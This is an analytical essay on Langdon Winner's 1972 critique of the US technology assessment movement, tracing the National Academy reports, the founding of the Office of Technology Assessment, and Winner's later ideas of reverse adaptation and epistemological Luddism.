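# Langdon Winner's 1972 Essay "On Criticizing Technology"

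## Technology assessment in the United States, 1969 to 1972

The American political theorist Langdon Winner published his essay "On Criticizing Technology" in the Winter 1972 issue of the journal *Public Policy* (volume 20, pages 35 to 59). He asked why serious political criticism of technology was so difficult and what form it could take. He aimed the essay at the technology assessment movement, a loose group of legislators, scientists, engineers and policy analysts who wanted government to study a technology's likely social effects before making decisions about it. According to Bennett in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization* (2021), a tribute to Winner's career, Winner thought the movement was ill-equipped for the deepest problems in its field.

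Winner came to technology through political theory and campus politics. He studied political science at the University of California, Berkeley, in the early 1960s. In *Autonomous Technology*, the book that followed the essay, Winner (1977) thanked his Berkeley teachers: Sheldon Wolin, John Schaar, Hanna Pitkin, Norman Jacobson and Thomas Morrison. Most of them belonged to the Berkeley School of political theory, whose members read Hobbes or Marx with current political problems in mind. Bennett thinks Wolin influenced Winner most. Wolin later argued that when democracy settles into institutions with hierarchies and experts, it pushes aside more direct self-government. Bennett supposes that Wolin was already forming this idea when he taught Winner. A student of Wolin's therefore had some reason to scrutinize a plan for experts to advise legislators about technology.

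Winner traced his interest in the subject to December 1964, when a speaker on the steps of Berkeley's Sproul Hall told students that there comes a time to "put your bodies upon the gears" and make the machine stop. Todd La Porte, who was asking questions about technology and politics, then helped him focus this interest. Winner wrote that La Porte's encouragement kept him going when he might have given up. He complained that his own discipline had left technology to the technicians. He observed that political thinkers had spent two centuries on industrial society, alienation and the misery of the working class, but had seldom made technology itself the subject.

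### Daddario's early warning system

The main advocate of technology assessment in Congress was Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired the House Subcommittee on Science, Research and Development. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974), his subcommittee reported in 1966 that Congress could use an early warning system for technological developments. On March 7, 1967, Daddario introduced a bill for a technology assessment board to supply Congress and the executive branch with technical information. After the bill failed, his subcommittee commissioned four studies, and he held hearings on technology assessment in 1969 and 1970.

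In *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, a briefing for members of Congress, Hahn and Chalk (1972) described technology assessment as a balanced analysis of all the significant consequences of an innovation for society, the environment or the economy, including indirect and delayed ones. They wrote that an assessor did not look only for harm, did not rule on whether anyone should use the technology, and could not stop or slow it. They used the word "technology" broadly, to cover social inventions as well as machines.

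The movement's founding texts were two reports of July 1969, both issued by the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, the parent of Daddario's subcommittee. *A Study of Technology Assessment* (1969) came from the National Academy of Engineering's Committee on Public Engineering Policy. *Technology: Processes of Assessment and Choice* (1969) came from a seventeen-member National Academy of Sciences panel, requested by Daddario and chaired by the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks. Winner (2021), in *The Democratic Shaping of Technology*, recalled that both academies saw an urgent need to recognise how far new technologies would shape society's basic institutions, and called for new bodies to study the prospects and advise on how to manage them.

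The sciences panel developed that argument at length. Its members included the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg and the social scientist Herbert Simon, along with men from Western Electric and Gulf General Atomic. They had planned to use case studies of past failures of foresight to ask how one might do better. Brooks wrote in his covering letter that they dropped this plan as impractical because technologies varied too much for any reasonable number of cases to be representative. They kept the case material for background and left it out of the report. The report, one of the movement's founding documents, therefore presents a design for an institution, with illustrations, but no finished assessment.

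### What the panel proposed

Brooks pointed out that companies and agencies already assessed technology whenever they decided to build, buy or regulate something. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Approaches and Recommendations*, the chapter containing its proposals, the panel objected that narrow groups made these assessments with narrow questions in mind. They overlooked the wider social and environmental setting, put too little value on keeping future options open, spent too little on research that might reduce surprises, and gave the public few chances to take part. The panel attributed some of this to poor data and weak theory, but more to institutions. The agency responsible for promoting a technology was often also the one that judged it. As an example, the panel cited the Federal Aviation Agency, which paid for studies of the sonic boom while it was responsible for developing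 a supersonic airliner.

*Structuring the Tasks of Assessment and Response*, an appendix by the National Academy of Sciences panel, sets out a method for sorting the problem. An assessor could start from a technology and trace its effects. The assessor could also start from a part of society such as housing, a piece of the environment such as an estuary, or an individual's life, and ask how various technologies together affect it. The panel wanted assessors to use both approaches because effects from distant sources tend to converge.

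The panel used "the automobile" to include the factories, dealers and service stations, the highway program, traffic control, accident law and liability insurance. Quoting a recent study, it traced one chain of effects through American cities. Cars and better transport let businesses and residents move outward, and compact cities spread into metropolitan areas. Poor and black residents of the core could not follow, partly because they lacked money and partly because of restrictions on where black people could live. Unemployment among them persisted even while the economy as a whole did well. An engineer who studied the car alone would probably have missed this, because housing discrimination was one of the causes.

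The panel also noted that some technologies are harder to assess in time to influence them. Power reactors and jet aircraft begin as a few very large projects, usually with public money, so an early assessment can make a difference. Cars, televisions and computers spread through many small market decisions, and people begin to notice the significant effects only once these technologies are in wide use. The panel added that even in these cases the government often had more influence than it appeared to have, since it built the highways and licensed the broadcasters.

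The report's most complete example is a city choosing between two ways to bring audio-visual teaching to its schools. It can broadcast instructional television to every school from a central source, or stock school libraries with film or videotape cartridges for teachers to use when they like. The assessor traces how each choice affects the people involved. Broadcasting ties the school day to a schedule and leaves less room for a teacher's own style, though it may be cheaper to organize and may bring the "best" material to more pupils. Cartridges let teachers fit the timing and content of the material to their own lessons. Anyone who wants the individual teacher at the center of education will therefore lean toward the cartridges.

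The panel then considered the effects of making this assessment public. School administrators may distrust the judgment of ordinary teachers and see their freedom as a threat to central control, and they would learn from the assessment which technology to oppose. Unless the teachers who stand to gain are as well organised as the administrators, an accurate and early account of the benefits could prevent those benefits. The panel proposed combining better assessment with better representation of weak and scattered interests, through citizens' groups, advisory panels and appointed spokesmen for those who had none.

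The panel's political analysis is shrewder than one might expect from a committee of scientists and executives. The panel was studying a shift of control from teachers to administrators, and it saw that the assessment would itself become part of the contest between them. It also warned that technology assessment could be misused as systems analysis sometimes had been, to lend "a misleading mantle of objectivity" to preferences people had already settled on.

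The panel wanted assessments to be done by a network of bodies, with one part close to the President and another close to Congress. On the executive side, it proposed enlarging the President's Office of Science and Technology and creating a new division in the National Science Foundation, which would pay universities, research institutes and others to carry out most of the studies. It thought the executive side's budget might eventually reach about $50 million, with some 80 percent going to outside contracts and grants. For Congress, it described two possibilities, a joint committee or a separate office with perhaps fifteen professional staff, and declined to choose between them. Its members disagreed about whether the executive or congressional side should carry more weight.

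The panel members agreed that the new bodies should have the power "to study and to recommend but not to act." They argued that a body that could veto technologies would attract political pressure it could not withstand and would lose its claim to be neutral. They also argued from principle that choosing among technologies means choosing among conflicting interests and values, which in a representative government is the job of politicians who answer to the public. The panel rejected the opposite arrangement, in which expert judgment replaces political debate, as technocracy.

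### What the panel left out

The panel initially limited its program to technologies that the federal government sponsored, regulated or otherwise strongly influenced. It gave little attention to military technology, though it conceded that leaving this out was "in a sense, absurd", since military work accounted for more than half of federal spending on research and development. It observed that the people who promoted new weapons also controlled most of the information about them, and that military projects such as computers, jet aircraft and nuclear reactors later passed into civilian use under the same loose standards of assessment. It suggested that some mechanism for assessing classified work might be possible, but did not develop the idea.

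Another limit, which the panel did not list, was that it took continuing technological progress as given and asked how to guide it "without sacrificing the benefits." The panel expected assessment to change the kind of innovation but doubted that it would reduce the total amount. In closing, it warned of both the uncontrolled effects of technology and "an unreasoned political reaction against all technological innovation." A reader with Winner's interests would have noticed that the panel did not pursue the question of whether a society might have good reasons to want much less of some whole class of technology.

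### From the report to the Act

*The Assessment of Technology* (Brooks 1970), an article in *Scientific American*, brought the recommendations to a wider public. The House committee reported the decisive bill, the fifth in a series, in August 1971. Hahn and Chalk report that the House passed it on February 8, 1972, by 256 votes to 118, and that the Senate passed its own version on September 14. They add that the two chambers settled their differences within three weeks and that the President signed the Technology Assessment Act on October 13.

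Winner's essay therefore came before the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It appeared in the first issue of the journal's volume for that year, at about the time of the House vote and some months before the President signed the bill. Bennett likewise treats it as a criticism of the OTA made before the office had its name. Winner was criticizing the movement's ideas and plans, since the OTA had not yet done any work.

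The Act created the congressional half of what the academy panel had wanted. The OTA would provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology and compare alternative ways of reaching the same goal. Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, and the director as a nonvoting member. The chairman of any congressional committee could request a study, as could the board, or the director after consulting the board. A twelve-member advisory council included ten people from outside government, whom the board would choose for eminence in science or engineering, experience in running technological activities, or contributions to education or public life. Congress authorised $5 million through June 1974.

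The Act kept the panel's rule that the assessment body should have no power to act, as Craig (1973) pointed out in *Technology Assessment*, a master's thesis in urban planning. But it gave the public a smaller part than the academy panel had wanted. The panel had called for formal channels for citizens' groups and a hearing for those who insisted on one. Under the Act, ordinary citizens could not request a study, and the OTA could release its supporting material to the public but had no general duty to do so. Hahn and Chalk expected contractors to carry out the assessments while OTA staff monitored and summarised them. They acknowledged that nobody had a good model for such an office and that it would be "dangerous to expect too much too soon."

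### The critics Winner wanted heard

Almost fifty years later, Winner recalled the rise of technology assessment as exciting, but said that as a political radical he had also noted its "rather conventional, technocratic disposition." He remembered sometimes suggesting that Jacques Ellul, Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse, three critics of technological society, should figure prominently in the discussion.

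Ellul, a French sociologist, used the word "technique" for all rational methods aimed at efficiency, in every field from manufacturing to administration and propaganda. He held that technique now developed by its own logic, and that people and governments adapted to it. Mumford, an American historian and critic, called a society a "megamachine" if it organised human beings like the parts of one great machine. He believed that an older, humane tradition of technology was still available, though Winner quotes him as saying that a return to it would take "something like a spontaneous religious conversion."

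Marcuse, a German-born philosopher widely read by the student left of the 1960s, argued that modern science, through its methods and concepts, had tied the domination of nature to the domination of human beings. Some people in the assessment field did know this work. Craig quoted Marcuse's argument in his thesis, alongside a remark by Admiral Hyman Rickover that pure science harms no one and only technology needs watching. He then defined technology assessment as a process by which the consequences of science and technology are "derived, forecasted, evaluated, and planned."

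## What Winner said stood in the way of criticism

"On Criticizing Technology" has no open edition, and the fullest accessible record of its themes is *Autonomous Technology*, which Winner published five years later. In a note to the book's second chapter, he refers readers to the essay for his views on "the assessment business". The pages around that note give his 1977 case against technology assessment, and the introduction explains why he thought people found technology so hard to criticize. He may have developed some of these ideas only after 1972.

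Bennett identifies the essay's target but does not retrace its argument. He does note that Winner, who was also writing rock criticism for *Rolling Stone* in those years, quoted a lyric by Don Van Vliet, the avant-garde rock musician known as Captain Beefheart, "I think more is really less." Bennett reads the line as an early form of epistemological Luddism, Winner's later proposal that people disconnect from a technical system for a time to learn how they depend on it. One lyric is weak evidence for that reading, but the line suits an essay aimed at a movement whose leading report expected assessment to redirect innovation without reducing it.

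### A word with too many meanings

Winner thought part of the trouble lay in the word "technology" itself, which could now mean anything and so, he concluded, "threatens to mean nothing." In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, he wrote, people spoke of machines, tools, factories and crafts. They used "technology" only for the practical arts or the study of them, and nobody argued about it. The 1909 edition of Webster's unabridged dictionary defined technology as "industrial science". By the 1961 edition, the definition had widened to all the means a people uses to provide itself with the objects of material culture. Winner thought even this was now too narrow, since people also applied the word to ways of altering psychological or spiritual states.

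Winner saw a political problem in this. Engineers had exact terms for building and running their own systems, but outsiders could not follow them, and the terms did little to describe what a system would do to a community. Ordinary language had not yet developed adequate terms either. Winner offered a few distinctions of his own, using "apparatus" for physical devices, "technique" for skills and procedures (a narrower sense than Ellul's), "organization" for factories, bureaucracies and other productive social arrangements, and "network" for large systems that link people and apparatus over great distances.

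Others at Berkeley had the same worry. Todd La Porte, who had encouraged Winner's work, wrote the working paper *Beyond machines and structures* (1974) in reply to an article by a Professor Billington. In it he complained that one word covered television sets, roads, kidney machines and nuclear power stations. He expected policymakers to make mistakes if they treated all these things as having similar social effects. He also objected that analysts applied cost-benefit calculations to projects whether or not anyone could sensibly put numbers on the benefits and costs.

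La Porte's remedy was to distinguish "adaptive" technologies, which their producers alter as people's values change, from "prescriptive" ones, which require people to change. A bus service can change its routes when people move. A rail line may run into districts where few people yet live, and it needs so many passengers to cover its costs that the city almost has to grow around it. A distinction like this lets a critic object to a particular rail scheme without seeming to oppose public transport, or technology in general.

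### Facts without bearings

Winner thought social scientists, who might have supplied the missing discussion, stopped just short of it. He complained that almost every book or article on the subject left mankind "holding the bag." The researcher showed that some technology was related to certain social changes, announced that it could do astounding good or evil, and left mankind to decide which.

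Winner blamed the way researchers used the distinction between facts and values. They treated questions of value as matters of personal preference that nobody could reason about. So the people who knew most about a technology fell silent just when the public had to decide what to do about it. In his view, the country had enough well-verified facts but lacked its "bearings", by which he meant a shared way of judging what the facts implied. He also disliked the habit of treating every problem as one of "change". Even if innovation stopped, he argued, people would still have to ask what place their existing technology should have in their lives.

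La Porte disagreed with Winner about the facts. He wrote that there was little systematic knowledge of how buildings shape personal relations, or of how a factory's design makes its workers more or less alienated. Americans, he said, had assumed for decades that new technology would do more good than harm, so they had seen no pressing reason to find out. La Porte seems to be right that there was far too little research, but Winner's complaint about researchers who avoid judgment can still be fair.

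### Critics as enemies of progress

Winner wrote that people ended up either loving technology or hating it because there was no common language and little reasoned argument about values. He described suggesting to scientists, engineers and managers that Americans had too often used technical solutions for political or moral problems, or that there might be better ways to organize television than nationwide corporate networks. His listeners accused him of making technology a "whipping boy" and of wanting to send everyone back to the Middle Ages, "with peasants dancing on the green."

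Winner reported that engineers typically replied to criticism by saying they were problem solvers. In their view, outsiders could bring them a problem but could not question the kind of solution without technical training, and any outsider who persisted must be "antitechnology". This reply rules out the questions Winner wanted to ask. Whether a few national companies should own television is a question about the solution, and someone can have a sensible view of it without knowing how to build a transmitter.

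These are Winner's recollections, and the engineer's speech looks like a composite of many conversations, so they cannot show how common the attitude was. Winner also had printed evidence. In July 1972 Vice President Spiro Agnew told a convention of printers that there would be supersonic airliners, then "Super SST's", then "Super-Super SST's", because mankind was not going to stop at the Boeing 747. The novelist Ayn Rand had written in 1971 that a restricted technology was "a contradiction in terms."

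Winner found a milder version of the same attitude in the National Academy of Sciences report of 1969. The panel repeatedly insisted that it did not want to "curb or restrain" technology, and that technology's benefits vastly outweighed its injuries. He called such statements "a kind of ritual oath" that anyone even slightly critical had to take before going further. The panel members may simply have believed what they wrote. Winner took a version of the oath himself near the end of the book, where he wrote "I live here too" after acknowledging that technology had on the whole served mankind well in health, mobility and material comfort.

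Winner returned to this complaint in *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), where he compared his work to literary criticism. Readers of literary criticism, he wrote, understand at once that a critic who examines a book closely has a positive purpose, but criticism of technology did not yet receive "the same glad welcome." The Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University, later used this passage as an epigraph.

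### Technological drift

Winner's case against the assessors depends on his account of how technology changes a society. His best example came from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the Sevettijärvi region for fishing trips. The herders soon replaced their skis and sleds with snowmobiles. They could then carry out the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals. The reindeer went wild, and their numbers fell, possibly because the mechanized roundups put too much strain on pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and maintain the machines and had to sell their stock and leave herding. Winner wrote that a highly egalitarian society became hierarchical almost overnight.

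The Skolts had chosen the snowmobile, but neither they nor anyone else had chosen what followed. Winner called this condition technological drift. People develop each technology for narrow reasons, and the technologies then interact in ways that no person or institution anticipated. Everyone may still control his own machine while society as a whole moves in a direction nobody chose. Winner preferred "drift" to "determinism" because he saw no law pushing events toward a fixed end.

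Winner thought drift created a particular problem for American democracy. According to the pluralist theory that runs from James Madison to the political scientist Robert Dahl, people recognize their own interests, organize around them and bargain with other groups. This works only if they recognize their interests in time. Someone harmed by polluted air, or by the spread of computerized records, often learns of the danger after the harm is done and can then ask for little except compensation. Winner called this new style of politics "barndoor closure", after the saying about closing the barn door once the horses have gone.

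The assessors had noticed the same problem, and Winner quoted the academy panel's observation that no institution had the job of making "the strongest possible case against a particular trend." They proposed early studies and better-organized interests as a remedy, but this did not impress Winner. He marveled at how liberal thinkers could do "patch jobs" on the flaws in their own theory, here with more data, more funding and "an alarm clock under the pillow."

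### Why better forecasts would not be enough

Winner began with an old warning, made by writers from Solon of Athens to Machiavelli, that nobody who acts can know how the action will end. The political theorist Hannah Arendt, on whose work he drew heavily here, explained that every deed sets off others, which set off more, so the consequences have no natural stopping point. Inventors were in the same position. Philo Farnsworth, who developed an early television tube, had very little idea of how television would affect society. An assessor therefore could not keep a promise to list all of a technology's effects.

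But Winner did not think that ignorance explained most of the damage. Anybody could have predicted that cities would get noisier, he pointed out, and somebody could have limited the noise before it endangered people's health. Nobody had, he argued, because the so-called unintended consequences of technology were "not not intended". People did not aim at the harm, but they seldom planned to prevent it either, because they valued technology for doing more than they had planned. They counted on the unplanned benefits and accepted the unplanned injuries in exchange. Winner concluded that technology is "most productive" when nobody foresees or controls its full range of results, and that Western societies had known this for two centuries. Demanding an account in advance of what the computer would do to civilized life, and then planning the changes, would have gone against their normal practice.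 He called this pattern "voluntary determinism".

If Winner was right, an early warning system would warn people who had already decided, without quite admitting it, that they would rather not know too soon.

In his last chapter Winner also objected to the form the warnings would take. Assessors and their allies treated technology as a source of risks to predict, costs to measure and burdens to share out fairly. They left the measuring largely to economists, so the public was asked how much it would pay for clean rivers, or whether jet noise outweighed the convenience of an airport in the middle of town. "Such questions are answered at the cash register," he wrote. His one piece of evidence from practice was the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, which required federal agencies to study the likely environmental effects of their projects and consider alternatives. According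 to Winner, it had produced a small industry of impact-statement writers, many of them guided by "the science of public relations."

The argument from the limits of foresight does little to weaken the assessors' case. Partial foresight is still useful, and the academy panel had drawn a sensible lesson from uncertainty when it asked decision-makers to put more value on keeping future options open. The example of city noise even supports the panel, since an assessment office could have predicted the noise and published the prediction. A researcher like Pelto could likewise warn the next community of herders. Winner has to maintain that publication would have changed little because too few people wanted limits. That is plausible, but it is a claim about how voters and legislators behave, and he supported it with his reading of the culture and a few telling quotations.

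Winner was also unfair to the panel when he reduced its program to more data and minor adjustments. The panel had blamed institutions more than poor data, and it had recognized in its school television example that an accurate assessment could help the stronger side. His point about the ritual oath was stronger. A body that promises beforehand not to restrain technology will find it awkward to recommend restraint, even when its own evidence supports it.

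### Kranzberg, Brooks and the road ahead

Two members of the academy panel had already given Congress their opinion of critics like those Winner admired. In 1970 Melvin Kranzberg surveyed the ideas of Ellul, Mumford and Marcuse for Daddario's subcommittee. As Winner quotes him, he concluded that such "wholesale indictments" might stimulate "nihilistic revolutionary movements" but that they contained very little about how to guide innovation toward socially useful ends. The same year Brooks told a Senate hearing that the pessimists had some evidence and had seized on a partial truth, but he thought their view sentimental and irrational. He denied that technological progress was largely autonomous, but also said that "man in fact has no choice but to push forward with his technology."

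Winner answered both men by examining the word "forward". He wrote that people pictured technology as a road on which a society could only advance or retreat, and admitted that he slipped into the image himself, "as easily as sneezing". Nobody, he wrote, imagined moving upward and to the right, or off at a thirty-four degree angle. People had also already decided that the road led to larger and more complex systems, built on the latest science, with more and more under central control. Anyone who questioned those systems therefore seemed to be asking for a return to the Stone Age.

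This is a good reply to Brooks, who denied that technology had escaped human control and almost immediately told the senators that humans had no choice. Part of what he said is defensible, because by 1970 hundreds of millions of people depended on industrial farming, electric power and modern medicine, and no government could have given these up without disaster. But a society that depends on technology can still reject a particular airliner or weapon, or organize its television differently. Some scientists had even told Winner that they had dropped lines of research for fear of their military uses, though he conceded that such refusals are seldom recorded.

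Kranzberg's objection is harder to answer. His talk of nihilism poorly described Mumford's hopes for a humane technology, and it tends to support Winner's complaint about how people received critics. But Kranzberg's practical point still holds. A legislator who accepts that there are many directions besides forward and backward still needs a way to choose among them, and neither the thirty-four degree angle nor a passing suggestion that television could have other owners provides one. Winner came close to conceding this near the end of the book, when he asked what help his conclusion offered and answered, "Very little." The exception he allowed was that the people who build and maintain technical systems might be willing to reconsider their work.

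## From the essay's proposals to Autonomous Technology, 1972 to 1977

The kind of criticism Winner wanted in 1972 survives mainly in the song lyric that Bennett reproduces. In it, Van Vliet decides that more is really less, "Given the world I see about me every day". Bennett takes this as a first, poetic version of the proposal at the end of *Autonomous Technology*. In that book's preface, Winner wrote that Van Vliet had influenced much of it "through his sense of the comedy of nature and artifice." He also thanked Van Vliet in *The Whale and the Reactor* for boosting his spirits. These acknowledgments show that Van Vliet mattered to Winner, but not that the lyric anticipated a political proposal. How much it did depends on what Winner proposed in 1977 and on the argument that led him there.

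### A bizarre idea as a clue

Winner used "autonomous technology" as a label for any view that technology is somehow out of human control. He called the idea "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, and was struck by how many level-headed people held it. The physicist Werner Heisenberg wrote that technical civilization had "gone far beyond any control through human forces." The biologist René Dubos thought that in theory technology could not escape human control, but that in practice it was following "an essentially independent course."

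Winner treated the idea that machines have wills as a clue to a failed expectation, not as a claim to prove. People call something out of control only if they expected to control it. In this case they expected to remain masters of their tools, and Winner wanted to find out where experience had stopped matching that belief. Most writers, he said, began with ordinary facts about politics and technology and worked up to the idea of runaway machines, whereas he started with that idea and worked back to its causes.

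Winner raised two objections to his own view at the outset. The first came from the political theorist George Kateb, who in *Utopia and Its Enemies* (1963) scoffed at the idea that machines would develop wills and make servants of their makers. Kateb put this dread of machines among "the stalest and most pervasive emotions of modern life", and thought that people who felt it denied the utopian possibilities of modern technology. The second objection, from Seymour Melman's *Pentagon Capitalism* (1970), was political. The physicist Ralph Lapp doubted that the United States could still control its own arms-making apparatus, and Melman replied, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." He thought that citizens who believed a weapons system controlled them would see little they could do about it. They would do better to identify the top decision-makers and learn how those people kept control.

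Winner admitted that his approach was one-sided and that notions of autonomous technology had sometimes accompanied antimodern and even fascist philosophies. He defended the approach only on the ground that the more obvious ways of talking about politics and technology hid some important questions. This is a fair answer to Kateb, since a stale emotion can still have a cause worth finding. It is a weaker answer to Melman, who could have cited one of Winner's own examples as proof that the idea of autonomous technology excuses the people in charge. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, blamed the extent of the Nazi crimes partly on modern technology, and his European and American readers willingly accepted this. Winner called the excuse intelligible but unjustifiable.

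Winner gave a better reply late in the book, where he discussed responsibility in large organizations. He argued that a very complex system gives everyone in it a seemingly valid excuse, so a search for the guilty party may turn up nobody. He called such systems "vast webs of extenuating circumstances." One of his examples was "plausible deniability", the practice of arranging beforehand not to learn of misdeeds, which the Watergate scandal had made familiar. But this example also supports Melman, because somebody has to make the arrangement, and that person is one of Melman's decision-makers.

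Melman had complained specifically about the picture of man in the grip of "a Frankenstein weapons system". Winner titled his last chapter "Frankenstein's Problem", referring to Mary Shelley's novel rather than the films, in which a monster breaks loose and kills at random. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein brings his creature to life, panics and runs away. When they next meet, more than two years later, the creature has taught itself to read and argues that its maker owes it a place among human beings. Winner took this as a parable about things that people create "but not in a context of sufficient care." On that reading, the makers of a technology remain responsible for it, and Melman would have had little reason to object.

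### Ends that fit the means

Winner argued that advanced technical systems often involve what he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." This reverses the ordinary picture of tool use, in which a person starts with an end, chooses a suitable tool, uses it, and judges the result against that end.

His clearest case is the College Entrance Examination Board's tests for American high-school students. Because a computer scored the tests, they could measure only what a student could show by filling in squares with a pencil during a four-hour examination. Seniors often spent most of their time practicing for this. People began to worry that basic writing skills were declining because multiple-choice tests did not measure them. An official of the testing organization relayed teachers' warning that if the Board did not test writing,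 schools would not value it and teachers would not require it. The tests were supposed to measure how well schools had educated their students, but they had begun to determine what the schools counted as education.

This example is persuasive because the original end, the instrument and the change are all visible. But the official's remark also points to a remedy, since the Board could require students to write something. Reverse adaptation in this case was a problem that an institution could correct once someone complained strongly enough.

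Winner thought the same process shaped everyday wants. In a country with telephones, the wish to talk to someone far away becomes a need for telephone service, and therefore a need to support and extend a nationwide network. He remarked that he voted for all of Consolidated Edison's technical interconnections every time he switched on his electric typewriter. But the telephone is a weaker case than the test. A woman who wants a telephone to call her sister still wants to talk to her sister, and the means has not obviously spoiled the end.

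Winner also applied the idea on a larger scale, to industrial systems that need heavy investment and long planning. Such a system depends on suppliers, customers and governments, all of whom may change their minds. Outsiders who hold firmly to their own purposes threaten the plan, so the system's managers have a reason to control those purposes as well. Winner drew on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who described how a firm that cannot rely on the market takes over its suppliers and outlets, or reduces the independence of the people it trades with. Customers, who in theory tell the firm what to make, then have less say.

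An economist would call this market power and see no need for a new term. Winner accepted that markets had influenced which inventions people developed, and said only that economic forces might not be decisive. The school tests support this suggestion better than the Galbraith example, which is weak evidence because a firm that buys up its suppliers may simply be protecting its profits.

If Winner was even partly right, reverse adaptation is a problem for technology assessment. An assessor who asks how well a technology meets people's needs treats those needs as a fixed standard, but in the cases Winner described, the technology had already helped to form them. A survey of American commuters in the 1970s would surely have found a strong need for cars, but the assessor would have learned little from it about whether building cities around cars had been a good idea.

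### Technology as legislation

Assessors, environmentalists and consumer advocates all believed that technology now required legislation, meaning more rules to increase its benefits and limit its harms. Winner replied that technology "in a true sense is legislation." He meant that technical arrangements, like laws, set the terms on which people live and work, and that by his time they did so more than conventional politics did. He compared new technologies to parts of a constitution that a society was adopting piece by piece with almost no debate, as though the delegates in Philadelphia in 1787 had slept through the convention. He called this somnambulism rather than determinism, presumably because a sleepwalker can wake up.

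La Porte expressed a similar idea in 1974, writing that prescriptive technologies have "an implicit image of future society embedded in their design." Winner extended this idea from particular technologies to the whole technical order, including the parts that nobody noticed anymore.

If technologies work like laws, critics should study old ones as well as new ones, because an old law binds people as much as a new one. Winner complained that social scientists looked only at new technologies such as supersonic airliners, cable television, satellites and computers, "jazzy topics" that could usually attract funding. They took for granted the devices that had become part of daily life decades earlier, and nobody proposed to investigate them. The OTA, created to give early warning, would naturally spend more time on the next airliner than on the highway system.

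Winner also thought that critics worried too much about how to regulate technology and not enough about whether to have it. He wrote that the decision to employ something at all far outweighs the matter of how people employ it. He made this sweeping claim without naming a particular device and the rule it had imposed. One of the best illustrations of his thesis comes from the academy panel, which he was attacking. In the panel's school television example, a city choosing between broadcasts and cartridges would also be making a rule about who runs the classroom. The panel discovered this by doing an assessment, which suggests that sufficiently alert assessors could use the method to find what Winner was looking for.

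The comparison with law was also hopeful, because it implied that people could change technologies as they change laws. Winner stated the principle: "Different ideas of social and political life entail different technologies for their realization." He imagined a perverse spirit who wanted to make citizens feel powerless, help technical elites dominate, and turn politics into a remote spectacle. He thought the spirit could do no better than to keep the systems Americans already had. He saw designing better systems as a joint job for engineers and political scientists.

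### Unplugging in order to learn

Winner offered the list of recommendations readers would expect, while half making fun of it. He proposed that inventors look for new kinds of technology and that the people a technology affects take part in planning and controlling it. Systems should be simple enough for nonexperts to understand and flexible enough to change later, and people should think less of any technology that makes its users more dependent. Above all, he wanted society to recover an old sense of which means are appropriate to a situation, along with the ability to say no.

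Winner was convinced that these measures pointed in the right direction, but he suspected that he had only used his "hat as a megaphone." Existing technologies already occupied the space and resources that new ones would need, and nobody knew how to design a technology for a different way of life. He thought the counterculture of the late 1960s had failed for this reason. Its members changed their clothes, music and language, and soon managers wore bell-bottoms and medallions too, but every practical network stayed as it was.

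So Winner looked for a way to get the missing knowledge. The nuclear chemist Glenn Seaborg had written that technology, being a human construction, "can be torn down, augmented and modified at will." Winner considered this almost pure fantasy, since nobody tore down working systems, but he took the idea of tearing technology down literally. He proposed that people dismantle or disconnect some technologies for a while to see what those technologies had been doing for them or to them. He called this epistemological Luddism, combining the philosophical term for the theory of knowledge with the name of the English textile workers who broke machines during the industrial revolution.

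Winner added that he wanted no sledgehammers and no danger to anyone's life or safety. But he had some respect for the original Luddites, who, as he described them, opposed a new machine unless it improved both the product and the work. His own method left that judgment for later. A group would first agree to give up a device or technique for a time. Winner expected its members to go through something like an addict's withdrawal, and he wanted them to study every need, habit and discomfort as evidence of how they had depended on it. Then they would decide whether to take it back and, if so, on what terms.

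Winner suggested the car, the television and the telephone as subjects but did not work through any of them. Suppose the households on a suburban street agree to leave their cars parked for a month and write down every trip they would have made and why. Some trips serve purposes they care about a great deal, such as visiting an elderly parent. Others are needed only because the nearest shop is now five miles away. A few are pure habit, and nobody misses them. At the end of the month the neighbors might take back all the cars, share a few, or petition the town for a shop and a bus. In terms of reverse adaptation, they have separated the wish to get somewhere from the wish to own a car.

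The month would also mislead them in one respect. The roads, the distant supermarket and the employer across town stay where they are, so the neighbors learn how hard it is to give up cars in a society built around them, but not what life would be like in a town that had developed without cars. Television is easier to test, since one family can switch it off and find most of its evenings free. The telephone is harder to test because its value depends on who else has one, and a person who gives it up alone mainly discovers that friends have stopped inviting them to things.

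Winner wanted to try the method on institutions too. People hoping to reform a factory, school, business or public agency could temporarily disconnect crucial links in its system and study the results. He admitted that the most likely result was "some variety of chaos and confusion", but thought this was perhaps better in the open than hidden, as it already was in many institutions. Once the routine had stopped, people could ask what the institution was for and whether they had any better idea than to reconnect it as before.

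The Luddite alternative Winner considered most significant was for society to refuse to repair technological systems as they broke down, which required no direct action. He observed that governments and companies spent enormous sums propping up sprawling cities with more freeways, suburbs, water supply, power, sewers and police, and then counted the spending as growth. He wrote that it might be better to "let dying artifice die" and then search for new ways of living.

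This is the weakest part of the proposal. Failing sewers and water supplies spread disease, and Winner had said only two pages earlier that he advocated nothing that would endanger life or safety. The first version was attractive mostly because neighbors who gave up their cars for a month had all agreed to it and could stop. A family whose water fails because the city has decided not to mend the pipes has not agreed to it, and the city may find that restoring the supply costs far more than maintaining it would have. Richer households can meanwhile buy bottled water or move away. People could have learned much of what Winner wanted to know from a trial closure of one freeway, with a set reopening date and a way for residents to object.

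Winner expected readers to find his suggestions impractical. He replied that this was "precisely the point", because people had handed practical matters over to technical systems for so long that any attempt to take back control would look absurd. His reply may explain some of the resistance to his suggestions, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems to leave broken.

### What goes back to 1972

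The book's note on "the assessment business" traces that quarrel to the essay, but Winner did not cite the essay for epistemological Luddism. His notes to that passage cite two histories of the Luddites and credit Larry Spence with formulating their two tests. He would probably have cited the essay again if he had first made his most striking proposal there. He also wrote that, as best he could tell, there had never been any epistemological Luddites, except perhaps the social critic Paul Goodman on occasion. He introduced reverse adaptation as a phenomenon that "I wish to call" by that name, which reads as if he were coining the term.

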